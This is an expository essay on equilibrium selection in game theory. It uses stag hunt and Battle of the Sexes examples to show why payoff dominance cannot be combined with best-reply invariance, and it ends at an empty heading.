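# Best-reply invariance and payoff dominance in equilibrium selection

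## Games with several equilibria and the search for one answer

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision makers, each with their own aims, jointly determine the outcome. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the players may care a great deal which one they end up in. Equilibrium selection is the study of which one rational players should expect. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) proposed criteria meant to single out one equilibrium in any game. Much of the debate about their theory is about which features of a game should be allowed to influence the choice of equilibrium.

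### A running example

The games at issue are non-cooperative, meaning that the players cannot make binding agreements unless the rules of the game provide for them. Any other agreement between them has to hold up without an enforcer. Van Damme (2014) points out in *Non-Cooperative Games* that the label is a little misleading, because it has nothing to do with what the players want.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game as a finite set of players, each with a finite set of pure strategies, which are the courses of action open to that player, and a payoff function, which assigns a number to every combination of pure strategies the players might choose. The players choose simultaneously and independently, and all of them know the game. The payoffs are utilities, which measure how much a player values an outcome, for whatever reason. A player who is unsure what will happen prefers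 the option with the highest expected payoff, which is the average payoff weighted by probability.

One small game will serve as an example throughout. Call it G. Two players each choose A or B, with the following payoffs (the row player's first):

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **B** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Games of this kind are called stag hunts, after a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both hunt it, but either can catch a hare alone. A is hunting the stag and B is hunting hares. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while the other does slightly better than if both had hunted hares, because there is no competition for them. The payoffs in G come from *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme 2002), which illustrates the selection problem with a slightly modified version of a game of Robert Aumann's.

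A player's best choice in G depends on what they expect the other player to do. Suppose you think the other player will choose A with probability p. Then A gives you 4 with probability p and nothing otherwise, an expected payoff of 4p. B gives you 3 with probability p and 2 with probability 1 − p, an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. A is better if 4p > 2 + p, that is, if p > 2/3, and B is better if p < 2/3. At p = 2/3 both strategies yield 8/3, so you are indifferent.

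A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others, or against given beliefs about those strategies. The best-reply correspondence lists all of each player's best replies to everything the others might do. It is called a correspondence rather than a function because a player can have more than one best reply to the same strategies. In G, A is a player's only best reply when the other plays A with probability above 2/3, and B is the only one when that probability is below 2/3. At exactly 2/3, every strategy is a best reply.

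A player may also use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over the player's pure strategies, for instance A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Read literally, this means that the player rolls a die before choosing, which many people find odd as an account of rational behaviour. Harsanyi offered another interpretation with the same arithmetic, in which the probabilities describe what the other players believe about someone whose choice they cannot foresee.

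A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, pure or mixed, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, but some games have none in pure strategies. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

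G has three equilibria. In the first, both players choose A, and a player who switches alone to B gets 3 instead of 4. In the second, both choose B, and a player who switches alone to A gets 0 instead of 2. These two equilibria are strict, meaning that each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other's. In the third, both players choose A with probability 2/3, and a player who switches alone neither gains nor loses.

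The distinction matters because expectations are rarely exact. A player need not be certain that the other will play A for A to be the only best reply; a probability above 2/3 is enough. B has a wider margin, since it is the only best reply whenever the probability that the other will play B is above 1/3. The mixed equilibrium has no margin. If a player's estimate of the probability that the other will play A rises from 2/3 to 0.67, A becomes strictly better, and if it falls to 0.66, B does. Harsanyi and Selten thought it more natural, for this sort of reason, to select a strict equilibrium where a game has one, which still leaves two candidates in G.

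### Payoff dominance

An obvious way to choose between the equilibria is to compare their payoffs. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. In G, each player gets 4 when both play A, 8/3 in the mixed equilibrium, and 2 when both play B, so the first equilibrium payoff-dominates the other two. A selection rule names exactly one equilibrium as the solution of each game it covers. Such a rule satisfies payoff dominance if, whenever one equilibrium payoff-dominates all the others, the rule picks it. It would seem perverse for rational players to expect one equilibrium when all of them would prefer another.

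Often, though, payoff dominance does not single out one equilibrium. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to meet but disagree about where. In van Damme's version, one meeting place is worth 5 to the first player and 1 to the second, the other is worth 1 and 5, and failing to meet is worth nothing to either. Both ways of meeting are strict equilibria, and neither payoff-dominates the other. There is also a mixed equilibrium, worth 5/6 to each player. Both strict equilibria payoff-dominate it, so the criterion rules it out but does not decide between the other two.

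Even in G, where the ranking is clear, it is less clear how it should affect a player's choice. B guarantees at least 2, whereas A may bring 0. To prefer A, you must think the other player is more than 2/3 likely to play A, and the other player is in the same position. You both know that you would both do better if you both played A, but each of you may doubt that the other will act on that knowledge, since the other has the same doubt. If each could trust the other to play A, each would play it, so van Damme asks when such trust exists and how it could arise where it does not.

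### Why a theory seems to need one answer

The best-known argument for expecting players to reach an equilibrium assumes that there is a single answer. This is a problem for the view that theorists need only list the equilibria, without determining which one the players will reach.

The argument comes from Nash's doctoral thesis of 1950. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, reproduce the passage and note that it appears in none of Nash's other publications. Nash asked what a rational prediction of rational players' behaviour would be. He required that the prediction be unique, that the players be able to deduce and use it, and that knowing it not lead any of them to act against it. If a theory predicted that in G the row player would choose A and the column player B, the row player, knowing the theory, would expect B. For the row player, playing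 A against B earns 0, while playing B earns 2, so the row player would depart from the prediction. A prediction that all the players know can therefore hold only if each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

If the theory predicts only that rational players of G will either both play A or both play B, a player who knows the theory still doesn't know which of these two equilibria to expect. The row player may expect the first and choose A, while the column player expects the second and chooses B. Both have followed the theory, but one gets 0 and the other gets 3, and the outcome is not an equilibrium. The inference that players who know the theory also know what the others will do therefore depended on the theory having one answer.

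Nash knew that some games avoid this difficulty. In the 1951 paper he called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that when each player picks their own part from some equilibrium, the parts together form an equilibrium, even if the players chose different ones. Every two-person zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, is solvable. G is not, as the mismatch of A with B shows, and Nash gave examples of his own that he labelled "unsolvable". One of them has two strict equilibria, the first giving the players 1 and 2 and the second giving them 2 and 1. Nash remarked that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" the first, but did not say what the tests were.

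The theory could instead name a set of acceptable strategies for each player, an approach game theorists have developed in detail. The most permissive version keeps the rationalizable strategies. To find them, one removes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about what the other players will do, then repeats this on the reduced game until no more can be removed. In G, both strategies survive, because A is a best reply if a player expects A, and B is a best reply if a player expects B. This version of the theory is consistent, but it doesn't help the two hunters choose between A and B.

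Another way out is to drop the assumption that players reason their way to an equilibrium. Nash's thesis also contains a mass-action interpretation, in which people drawn from large populations play the game repeatedly and learn from experience which strategies earn more. If more than two thirds of a population currently play A, then A earns more than B and the rest learn to play A, while if fewer do, the population moves toward B. Where the population ends up depends on where it began, so the theory doesn't have to select one equilibrium. It has to do so when players meet a game once, with only the game and their own reasoning to go on.

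### What Harsanyi and Selten set out to build

Harsanyi and Selten took up that second picture. They began by trying to extend Nash's theory of bargaining to bargainers who lack information about each other, and ended with a theory of equilibrium selection for games in general. They meant it to be comprehensive. One can remodel a cooperative game, with its coalitions and enforceable contracts, as a non-cooperative game of bargaining over those contracts, so a rule that picks a single solution for every non-cooperative game does the same for cooperative games.

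Van Damme derives the theory from three postulates. First, a theory of rationality should recommend exactly one strategy to each player. Second, the recommendation should be self-enforcing, meaning that no player who expects the others to follow it has a reason to deviate. As in Nash's argument, these two postulates imply that the recommendation must be an equilibrium. Third, the theory should be universally applicable, whatever the circumstances in which the game arises.

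The last of these, which Harsanyi and Selten called the assumption of endogenous expectations, is the unusual one. Under it, the solution should depend only on the mathematical structure of the game, and the players' expectations of each other should come from that structure alone. If two hunters who have gone after stags together for twenty years and two strangers are both playing the game G, the solution must be the same for both pairs. A theorist who thinks the twenty years matter has to write them into the game, as earlier moves or as information, and solve that larger game.

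Not everyone accepts that every game should have a single solution. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, who worked in the 1980s on criteria for ruling out unreasonable equilibria, allowed a game to have several solutions, which leaves room for the context to decide among them. Van Damme considers the two approaches incompatible but each coherent. Readers who side with Kohlberg and Mertens can treat what follows as conditional, as an account of what we can ask of a solution if each game is to have only one.

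For those who do want one answer, it is unclear what a game's "mathematical structure" includes. Presumably it excludes the names of the strategies and the scale on which we measure a player's payoffs. It might include the way a long game breaks up into shorter ones, which Harsanyi and Selten's procedure uses by solving the parts first. One could also hold that only the best-reply correspondence counts, since it alone determines which strategies a player with given beliefs should choose. In G, the number 2/3 would then be all that is relevant, and it is not obvious how the fact that 4 is more than 2 could still matter. The questions are then which changes to a game should leave its solution unchanged, and whether a single selection rule can satisfy all the attractive answers.

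## Renaming players and strategies, and rescaling payoffs

The least controversial changes are those that alter only how we describe a game. Consider the following table:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 30, −2 | 20, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 2 | 0, 1 |

This game is the stag hunt G with its strategies renamed and its payoffs changed. Bottom and Left correspond to A, and Top and Right to B. The row player's payoffs are ten times those in G, and the column player's are 2 lower. If Left has probability p, the row player prefers Bottom when 40p > 30p + 20(1 − p), or p > 2/3, as in G. A rule that selects A for both players in G should therefore select Bottom and Left here.

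### Isomorphic games

An isomorphism between two games matches the players of one game one-to-one with the players of the other, and each player's strategies one-to-one with the strategies of that player's counterpart. The payoffs must also agree, up to a change of scale. Suppose that player i in the first game corresponds to player j in the second, and that the combination of strategies s corresponds to s′. Then there must be a positive number αᵢ and a number βᵢ, the same for every s, such that

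vⱼ(s′) = αᵢuᵢ(s) + βᵢ,

where u stands for payoffs in the first game and v for payoffs in the second. Ham (2011), in *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games*, calls the function on the right a positive linear transformation. In the example, α is 10 and β is 0 for the row player, while α is 1 and β is −2 for the column player. A selection rule is invariant under isomorphism if the solutions it gives to isomorphic games always correspond.

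Some definitions leave out the change of scale. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires corresponding payoffs to be equal, so G and the table above are not isomorphic under its definition. This makes no difference for a selection rule if we separately require that its solution not depend on scale. We can get from G to the table by renaming and then rescaling, and neither step may change the solution. Harsanyi and Selten wanted the solution in their theory not to depend on names or scale.

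The case for ignoring the names of players and strategies is that names give no one a reason to choose differently. The payoffs include whatever the players care about, so if someone dislikes doing something called "defecting", their payoffs should reflect that. If a rule favoured whichever player came first in the table, the same person would also get different advice depending on who drew up the table.

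The case for ignoring scale depends on what utilities are. In the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain conditions, we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Any positive linear transformation of these numbers works equally well, since multiplying them all by 10 or adding 5 to each doesn't change which lottery has the higher expected number. Likewise, the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales have different zeros and units, but neither is more correct.

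Other transformations can change the game even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. If we square every payoff in G, A becomes the better choice when p > 4/11 instead of p > 2/3, so the new payoffs describe players who are more willing to take risks. Some transformations preserve every best reply but aren't changes of scale, such as adding to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on what the opponent does. It is much harder to decide whether a rule should ignore these.

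Payoff dominance doesn't change when we rescale payoffs, even if we rescale each player's payoffs separately. It depends only on whether each player gets a higher payoff in one equilibrium than in another, and a positive linear transformation can't reverse that comparison.

Rescaling one player's payoffs can change which equilibrium has the largest total payoff. Suppose a game has two strict equilibria, one worth 5 to the row player and 1 to the column player, the other worth 2 and 3. The totals are 6 and 5, so a rule that chooses the largest total picks the first equilibrium. Now double the column player's payoffs, which doesn't change that player's preferences. The totals become 7 and 8, and the rule picks the second. Doubling only one player's payoffs would be wrong if a unit of utility meant the same thing for both players. That may be true in some cases, but we can't infer it from the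 players' preferences between lotteries, so a theory that relied on it would need information that is not in the game as defined here.

### Symmetric games need symmetric solutions

Some games have symmetries, which are isomorphisms from the game to itself that rearrange players or strategies. In G, for example, we can swap the two players, matching A with A and B with B, and the payoffs stay the same.

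If a rule ignores names, every symmetry of a game must leave the rule's solution unchanged. A symmetry is an isomorphism from the game to itself, so it must take the solution to a solution of the same game, and the rule selects only one. Van Damme accordingly lists symmetric solutions for symmetric games among the implications of Harsanyi and Selten's postulates. Nash proved in the 1951 paper that every finite game has an equilibrium that all of its symmetries leave unchanged, so the rule always has an equilibrium to choose.

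How strong this requirement is depends on the definition of symmetry. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition, all players have the same strategy labels, and swapping players while keeping those labels fixed must leave the payoffs unchanged. *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry* (2013) calls this label-dependent. Nash's definition also allows strategies to be renamed. Matching pennies is symmetric only under Nash's definition, because swapping the players preserves the payoffs only if heads and tails are also swapped for one of them.

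In *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation*, Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg (2000) define a symmetry as a rearrangement of the players for which some accompanying renaming of strategies preserves the payoffs. They point out that this differs from Harsanyi and Selten's definition. Their definition works well for testing whether players are interchangeable, but a selection rule that ignores names must also respect symmetries that keep every player in place and only shuffle strategies.

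The Battle of the Sexes is symmetric on both Nash's definition and that of Sudhölter and colleagues. Here it is with smaller payoffs than before:

| | Concert | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Concert** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The row player prefers the concert and the column player prefers the football. If we swap the players and also swap the concert with the football, we get the same game, but the equilibrium in which both go to the concert becomes the one in which both go to the football. A rule that does not depend on the names of players or strategies therefore cannot select either equilibrium.

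It can only pick an equilibrium in which each player chooses their own favourite with the same probability q. If q is 1 or 0, the players miss each other, and either could gain by switching, getting 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. So q lies strictly between 0 and 1, and each player must be indifferent between the two places. For the row player, the concert is worth 3(1 − q), since the column player goes there with probability 1 − q, and the football is worth q. These are equal when q = 3/4.

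Each player then expects a payoff of 3/4, because they meet only three times in eight, and half of those meetings are at the place the player likes less. Either strict equilibrium would give one player 3 and the other 1, so both would get more than 3/4. Both strict equilibria therefore payoff-dominate the solution. To get this result, we assumed only that the rule ignores names and picks exactly one equilibrium.

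### What remains of payoff dominance

This does not contradict payoff dominance, since no equilibrium in the Battle of the Sexes payoff-dominates all the others. When a game does have such an equilibrium, it must be symmetric, because a symmetry of the game would turn it into an equilibrium that also payoff-dominates all the others, and a game can have only one of those. But we do have to give up the stronger and rather natural demand that no equilibrium should payoff-dominate the solution.

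Harsanyi and Selten avoid the clash by comparing payoffs only within a list of candidates. In van Damme's summary of their procedure, the list for a game like this one begins with the strict equilibria. The theorist removes candidates that others dominate, giving payoffs priority over risk. If several candidates survive and none dominates another, the theorist replaces them with a single equilibrium. To find it, the theorist supposes that all players initially expect an even mixture of the surviving candidates, then adjusts those expectations step by step until they form an equilibrium.

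In the Battle of the Sexes, the two strict equilibria tie. Because the even mixture is symmetric, the process leads to the symmetric equilibrium, which has a payoff of 3/4. Both strict equilibria payoff-dominate it, but they are no longer on the list by then.

A game from Tewolde and colleagues illustrates the procedure when the players have no conflict of interest. Two players each name a colour. They get 10 each if both name red, 12 each if they match on yellow, blue or green, and nothing if their colours differ. Yellow, blue and green are interchangeable, so a symmetric solution must give all three the same probability. Choosing among the three at random gives each player an expected payoff of only 4, because the players match a third of the time. The best symmetric equilibrium is for both to name red.

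Harsanyi and Selten's steps also select red. Red is eliminated at first, because each of the other colours gives both players more. The other three tie, so a random choice among them replaces them. Red was not part of the tie, so it returns to the list, where its payoff of 10 now exceeds the random choice's payoff of 4.

In both games, payoff dominance therefore decides only among equilibria that respect the game's symmetries. We can require directly that the solution respect every symmetry of the game and that no other equilibrium that does so give every player more. This requirement still selects A in G, since all three equilibria of G are symmetric.

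Restricting the candidates to symmetric equilibria can still leave many. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses a version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure with this restriction to make benchmark predictions for a large set of symmetric two-player games. One of the games has 10,051 symmetric equilibria. Among the games with more than one symmetric equilibrium, the procedure chose a payoff-dominant equilibrium in 328 and a risk-dominant one, roughly the safer choice, in 1,026.

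### Breaking the symmetry

Sensible people who go for one of the better equilibria may go for different ones. If each player in the Battle of the Sexes aims for the equilibrium they like best, both get nothing. Tewolde and colleagues make the same point with chicken, where two players each decide whether to give way. In their version's symmetric equilibrium, each player gives way with probability 0.9 and has an expected payoff of −0.1. If each holds out for their preferred equilibrium instead, neither gives way and both get −10.

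To do better, the players need something that distinguishes one good equilibrium from another. In the formal theory, a tiny difference in payoffs is enough. If matching on yellow, blue and green were worth 11.9, 12 and 12.1, the three colors would no longer be symmetric, and the equilibrium in which both players name green would payoff-dominate every other. It seems odd for so small a change to move the solution from red to green. Tewolde and colleagues cite van Damme's argument that the slightest uncertainty about such payoffs may be reason enough for both players to stay with red.

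The players could also coordinate using a coin toss that both can see, agreeing on the concert if it lands heads and the football if it lands tails. Each would then have an expected payoff of 2. This treats the players alike and doesn't depend on names. But they would no longer choose independently, and the theory can't rely on a coin that isn't part of the game.

If the players meet repeatedly, the history of play can replace the coin. In the colour game, Tewolde and colleagues have each player begin by choosing at random among yellow, blue and green. Once the players match, they stick with that colour. Until then, each repeats their own last choice or copies the other's, with equal probability, so they have an even chance of matching in every round after the first. On average, they fail to match in fewer than one and a half rounds. Over eight rounds or more, they can expect to earn more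 than they would by always naming red, and their long-run average payoff is 12. Both players use the same strategy throughout, and only chance determines which colour they end up with. Harsanyi and Selten can accept this kind of history because the earlier rounds are part of the game, but it doesn't help people who meet only once.

The order of moves can matter even when it affects neither payoffs nor information. Sudhölter and colleagues describe a Battle of the Sexes in which the row player chooses first and the column player chooses second, without knowing the row player's choice. The payoff table is the same as when both choose simultaneously, but the researchers think the row player's favourite outcome is now the more likely one, and they cite experimental work by Rapoport in support. If they are right, people take account of the order of moves, which the table leaves out.

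Labels are a more direct way to break the symmetry. Suppose someone prints the word "yellow" in large type and the other colours in small type. Both players may notice this, expect each other to notice it, and so name yellow. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2013), in *Hidden symmetries and focal points*, give a formal account of how this could work. A game's presentation, which they call its frame, determines which symmetries the players still have to respect. A focal point respects these symmetries and follows a norm that is not specific to the game. In the example, blue and green remain interchangeable but yellow is now distinct from them, so yellow becomes a symmetric candidate like red. If the norm favours higher payoffs, the players choose yellow and get 12.

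Letting the solution depend on the labels players see keeps much of the invariance to renaming, since names that the frame does not distinguish still have no effect. But it gives up Harsanyi and Selten's assumption of endogenous expectations. Two pairs of players with identical payoffs may get different solutions because they saw different labels, and someone who knows only the payoffs can't say what either pair should do. The players in a pair must also see the same labels and find the same ones striking, which is a lot to expect of strangers or of artificial agents trained separately. Harsanyi and Selten's theory does not need this shared background, but in a Battle of the Sexes played once, it gives each player an expected payoff of only 3/4.

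## Best-reply invariance and why it contradicts payoff dominance

Some changes to a game alter what the players receive without giving any of them a reason to choose differently. Suppose a sponsor pays each hunter in G an extra 3 whenever the other hunter goes after hares. The result is the following game, G′:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **B** | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |

A hunter who thinks the other will play A with probability p now expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p from A and 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p from B. A is better when p > 2/3, just as in G. The sponsor's payment is an opponent-dependent term, meaning that it depends only on what the other hunter does, so a hunter can't increase it by switching strategies.

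Best-reply invariance requires a selection rule to give the same solution to any two games with the same players, strategies and best-reply correspondence. If the rule also does not depend on names, the requirement extends to games that meet these conditions after renaming. G and G′ have the same best replies, so a rule that satisfies the requirement must select the same equilibrium in both.

### How different two games with the same best replies can be

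Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, define three relations between games, each looser than the one before. The tightest is von Neumann–Morgenstern equivalence. Two games g and g′ stand in this relation if, for each player i, there is a positive weight wᵢ and an opponent-dependent term Qᵢ such that

gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = wᵢg′ᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + Qᵢ(a₋ᵢ),

where aᵢ is the player's own strategy and a₋ᵢ is what the others do. A positive linear transformation is the special case in which Qᵢ is a constant. G and G′ are equivalent in this sense, with both weights equal to 1.

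Qᵢ cancels out when a player compares two strategies against the same opposing strategies, so the gain from switching is always multiplied by wᵢ. In G, A is better by 1 when the other player plays A, and B is better by 2 when the other player plays B. In every game von Neumann–Morgenstern equivalent to G, the second advantage is still twice the first.

Better-response equivalence requires only that, for every belief about the others and every pair of strategies, the same strategy is better in both games. The sizes of the gains may change more freely. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose that defecting gains a player 1 if the other cooperates and 2 if the other defects, and that these gains then change to 5 and 1. Defecting is still better for every belief, so the games are better-response equivalent. They are not von Neumann–Morgenstern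 equivalent, because one gain has grown fivefold while the other has halved. Morris and Ui show that, setting aside exact coincidences among payoffs, the two relations differ only in games where some strategy is strictly dominated, meaning that another strategy is better whatever the opponents do.

Best-response equivalence, the loosest of the three, requires only that each belief make the same strategies best in both games, however the player ranks the rest. Best-reply invariance uses this relation, and Morris and Ui give an example to show how much looser it is. Two players have the same three strategies, and the table lists one player's payoffs, with that player's strategies in the rows and the opponent's in the columns. The numbers x and y can be any positive numbers.

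| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | x | −x | −2x |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | −2y | −y | y |

Call this game g(x, y), and let π₁, π₂ and π₃ be the probabilities with which a player expects the opponent to choose each strategy. Strategy 1 beats strategy 2 when π₁ > π₂ + 2π₃, and strategy 3 beats strategy 2 when π₃ > π₂ + 2π₁. Neither condition depends on x or y. They can't both hold, because the first implies π₁ > π₃ and the second implies π₃ > π₁. So if strategy 1 or strategy 3 beats strategy 2, it also beats the remaining strategy, and a player can find the best strategy without comparing 1 and 3 directly. The best replies are therefore the same for all positive x and y.

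The comparison between strategies 1 and 3 depends on x and y. Suppose you expect the opponent to choose the three strategies with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Strategy 1 then has an expected payoff of −0.9x, strategy 3 has −0.6y, and strategy 2 has 0, which is the best. Strategy 3 is second best if x and y are both 1, but strategy 1 is second best if x is 1 and y is 2. The two games are best-response equivalent but not better-response equivalent, even though neither has a dominated strategy.

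In general, again leaving aside coincidental payoffs, best-response equivalence fixes the relative sizes of gains only between strategies that can tie for best. In the example, strategies 1 and 2 can tie, and so can 2 and 3, but each pair may have its own weight. According to Morris and Ui, gaps like this always arise in games with diminishing marginal returns, where each step up a scale of strategies adds less than the one before.

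When each player has only two strategies, knowing the best reply is enough to rank both. If neither strategy is dominated, as in G, the three relations coincide. The games with the same best replies as G are therefore exactly those obtained by rescaling each player's payoffs and adding terms that depend only on the opponent's strategy. For stag hunts, the dispute over best-reply invariance is about whether a selection rule should ignore these terms.

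### The case for ignoring the opponent-dependent term

The main argument for ignoring an opponent-dependent term is that it can't affect what a player should do, whatever that player believes. If you think the other hunter will play A with probability p, the sponsor's payment adds 3(1 − p) to your expected payoff whether you play A or B. At p = 0.7, A is worth 2.8 and B is worth 2.7 in G, while in G′ they are worth 3.7 and 3.6. You would rather be playing G′, but A is better than B by 0.1 in both games.

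Much of game theory already doesn't depend on these terms. Nash equilibrium and rationalizability depend only on best replies, so both give the same answer in G and G′. The same is true of fictitious play, a model of learning in which each player chooses a best reply to the frequencies with which the others have played so far. If players start with the same history and break ties in the same way, they will make the same choices in every round of G and G′. The sponsor's payments also make no difference to players who make mistakes, but fewer of them when more is at stake, because the payments don't change how much a player gains by switching.

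Game theorists use this freedom in their proofs. If we subtract 3 from each player's payoff in G whenever the other plays A, both players get 1 for matching on A, 2 for matching on B and 0 for a mismatch. Their payoffs are now identical, which makes the game easier to analyse, and it has the same equilibria as G. A game that we can convert to shared payoffs in this way, with rescaling if necessary, is a weighted potential game. Morris and Ui remark that papers dealing only with the equilibria of such games rely on nothing more than best-response equivalence.

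Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, considers transformations that change each player's payoffs separately for each combination of strategies. If such a transformation preserves the equilibria of every game, it also preserves all best replies, and it can only multiply each player's payoffs by a positive constant and add terms that depend on the opponents' strategies alone. The change from g(1, 1) to g(x, y) doesn't contradict this, because the same transformation would change the best replies in other games.

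Some concepts use more than best replies. Proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson introduced, assumes that players make mistakes with larger payoff losses much less often than mistakes with smaller ones, so it depends on how a player ranks the strategies that aren't best replies. The change from g(1, 1) to g(1, 2) can alter that ranking, but adding an opponent-dependent term can't.

Jean-François Mertens gave the most thorough defence of the idea, which he called ordinality. In *Ordinality in non cooperative games* (2004, first appeared in 1987), he started with a definition so abstract that it seemed unmanageable and derived a simple test from it. Hillas and Kohlberg explain the reasoning more plainly in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (1996). Once a player's beliefs about the others are fixed, the player faces an ordinary decision problem and will follow a recommendation only if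 it is a rational choice in that problem. If every belief leads each player to the same rational choices in two games, then any combination of choices and beliefs that is consistent in one game is also consistent in the other, so the same behaviour is self-enforcing in both.

Mertens's test compares best replies only for beliefs that give positive probability to every strategy of the other players. The restriction comes from the view that a rational player avoids a strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Renaming strategies makes no difference to the test, and neither does adding a strategy that duplicates a mixture of existing ones.

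Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate the argument with a stag hunt much like G. Both players get 9 if they hunt the stag and 8 if they hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 7. Subtracting 7 from each player's payoff whenever the other hunts the stag gives a game in which both get 2 if they hunt the stag, 8 if they hunt hares and 0 if they choose differently. Both equilibria remain self-enforcing after the subtraction.

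They add that this concerns which behaviour is self-enforcing, and that they don't claim it for the strategies people will actually play. They quote Mertens as saying that there is "no argument whatsoever" that the choice among equilibria should depend only on some particular aspect of the game. So the theorist who did most to develop ordinality did not offer it as a reason for best-reply invariance in a selection rule, and getting from one to the other takes a further step.

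One argument for the step starts from Harsanyi and Selten's assumption that the players' expectations must come from the game itself. In G, whether I should play A depends on how likely I think you are to play A. If you are rational, your choice depends on how likely you think I am to play A, and so on. At each stage, the only fact about the payoffs we use is that A is the better reply when the probability that the other player plays A is above 2/3. We never use the fact that we would each get 4 in one equilibrium and 2 in the other. If expectations can rest only on reasoning of this kind, the solution can depend only on best replies.

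### The case against

A critic can reply that this reasoning never produces an expectation. It derives each hunter's action from a belief about the other, whose action depends in turn on a belief about the first, so something else has to settle where the chain starts. The equilibrium payoffs seem a natural candidate, because both hunters know them and care about them. On this view, an opponent-dependent term can change what a player does by changing what the player expects, even though it has no effect once the expectation is fixed.

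The term changes which equilibrium the players prefer. In G both hunters prefer the one in which they hunt the stag, but in G′ both prefer the one in which they hunt hares, which gives them 5 each instead of 4. The sponsor's payment also changes what each hunter wants the other to do. In G you want the other to hunt the stag, even if you are hunting hares yourself, since you then get 3 instead of 2. In G′ you want the other to do whatever you are doing. This could matter a great deal if the hunters could talk beforehand, but they can't in either game.

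Best-reply invariance, combined with the requirement that a rule ignore names, can force the rule to select an equilibrium with much lower payoffs than another. In Morris and Ui's game with x and y both equal to 1, swapping strategies 1 and 3 for both players leaves the game unchanged, so the rule must select an equilibrium in which each player gives those two strategies the same probability, q. Against such an opponent, strategies 1 and 3 are each worth q − 1, which is negative, so the only best reply is strategy 2. Both players therefore choose 2 and get 0. Best-reply invariance requires the same solution for g(1000, 1), which has the same best replies. Both players get 0 in that game too, although both choosing strategy 1 is also a strict equilibrium and would give them 1,000 each.

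A defender of best-reply invariance would point out that the potential loss has grown along with the potential gain. A player who chooses 1 while the other chooses 2 loses 1,000, and whatever x is, strategy 1 is worth choosing only if the other player is more than 50 per cent likely to choose it too. This fairly describes the position of a player who doesn't know what to expect. But the players are supposed to know the theory, and a theory that recommended strategy 1 would be just as self-enforcing as one that recommended strategy 2, and would make both players much better off.

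The disagreement is about whether players have a reason to hold an expectation if everyone would gain from it. Ordinarily they don't, since wishing for good weather is no reason to expect it. The analogy is weaker for G, because each hunter is trying to predict the choice of someone in the same position, who has the same wish and knows that the first hunter has it. The definition of a best reply doesn't settle which view is right, so a theorist who wants to use payoffs, or exclude them, has to state that as a separate assumption.

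### The contradiction

No selection rule that covers both G and G′ can satisfy payoff dominance and best-reply invariance. Suppose one did. In G, the equilibrium in which both players play A payoff-dominates the others, so the rule must select it.

G′ has the same equilibria. Each player gets 4 when both play A and 5 when both play B. In the mixed equilibrium, where each plays A with probability 2/3, each gets 3 + 2/3 = 11/3. Now the equilibrium in which both play B payoff-dominates the others, so the rule must select it.

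But the two games have the same best replies, since in both A is better when p is above 2/3 and B is better when p is below 2/3. Best-reply invariance therefore requires the rule to select the same equilibrium in G and G′. It has already selected different ones, so no such rule exists.

The proof requires the rule to select one equilibrium in each of two games, and what the rule does in other games doesn't matter. Both games are symmetric, but the proof doesn't assume that the rule respects symmetry. We could change every payoff in G slightly, so that the game is no longer symmetric, and the same payment of 3 would still reverse the ranking. The proof also assumes nothing about how the solution of a game should relate to the solutions of its parts.

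The contradiction also holds under weaker forms of best-reply invariance, which require the rule to ignore only changes that preserve better responses, or only those that preserve von Neumann–Morgenstern equivalence. G′ differs from G only in a term set by the opponent's strategy, so either requirement still forces the rule to treat the two games alike.

G isn't special, either. Suppose E is any strict equilibrium of a two-player game, and we add K to each player's payoff whenever the other plays their part of E. This doesn't change the best replies. At E, both players get K for certain. In any other equilibrium, each player's probability of getting K is below 1 and can't come arbitrarily close to it, because if one player were almost sure to play their part of E, the other's only best reply would be to play theirs, and the first player's only best reply to that would be to play their part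 of E for certain. So if K is large enough, E payoff-dominates every other equilibrium.

In G, paying each player more than 2 whenever the other plays B makes B payoff-dominant. In the Battle of the Sexes from the previous section, paying each player 3 whenever the other goes to the concert makes the concert worth 6 and 4, while the football is still worth 1 and 3. Best replies therefore don't limit which strict equilibrium payoff dominance can select. In any two-player game with at least two strict equilibria, we can reproduce the contradiction by making first one and then another payoff-dominant.

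### Weakening one of the requirements

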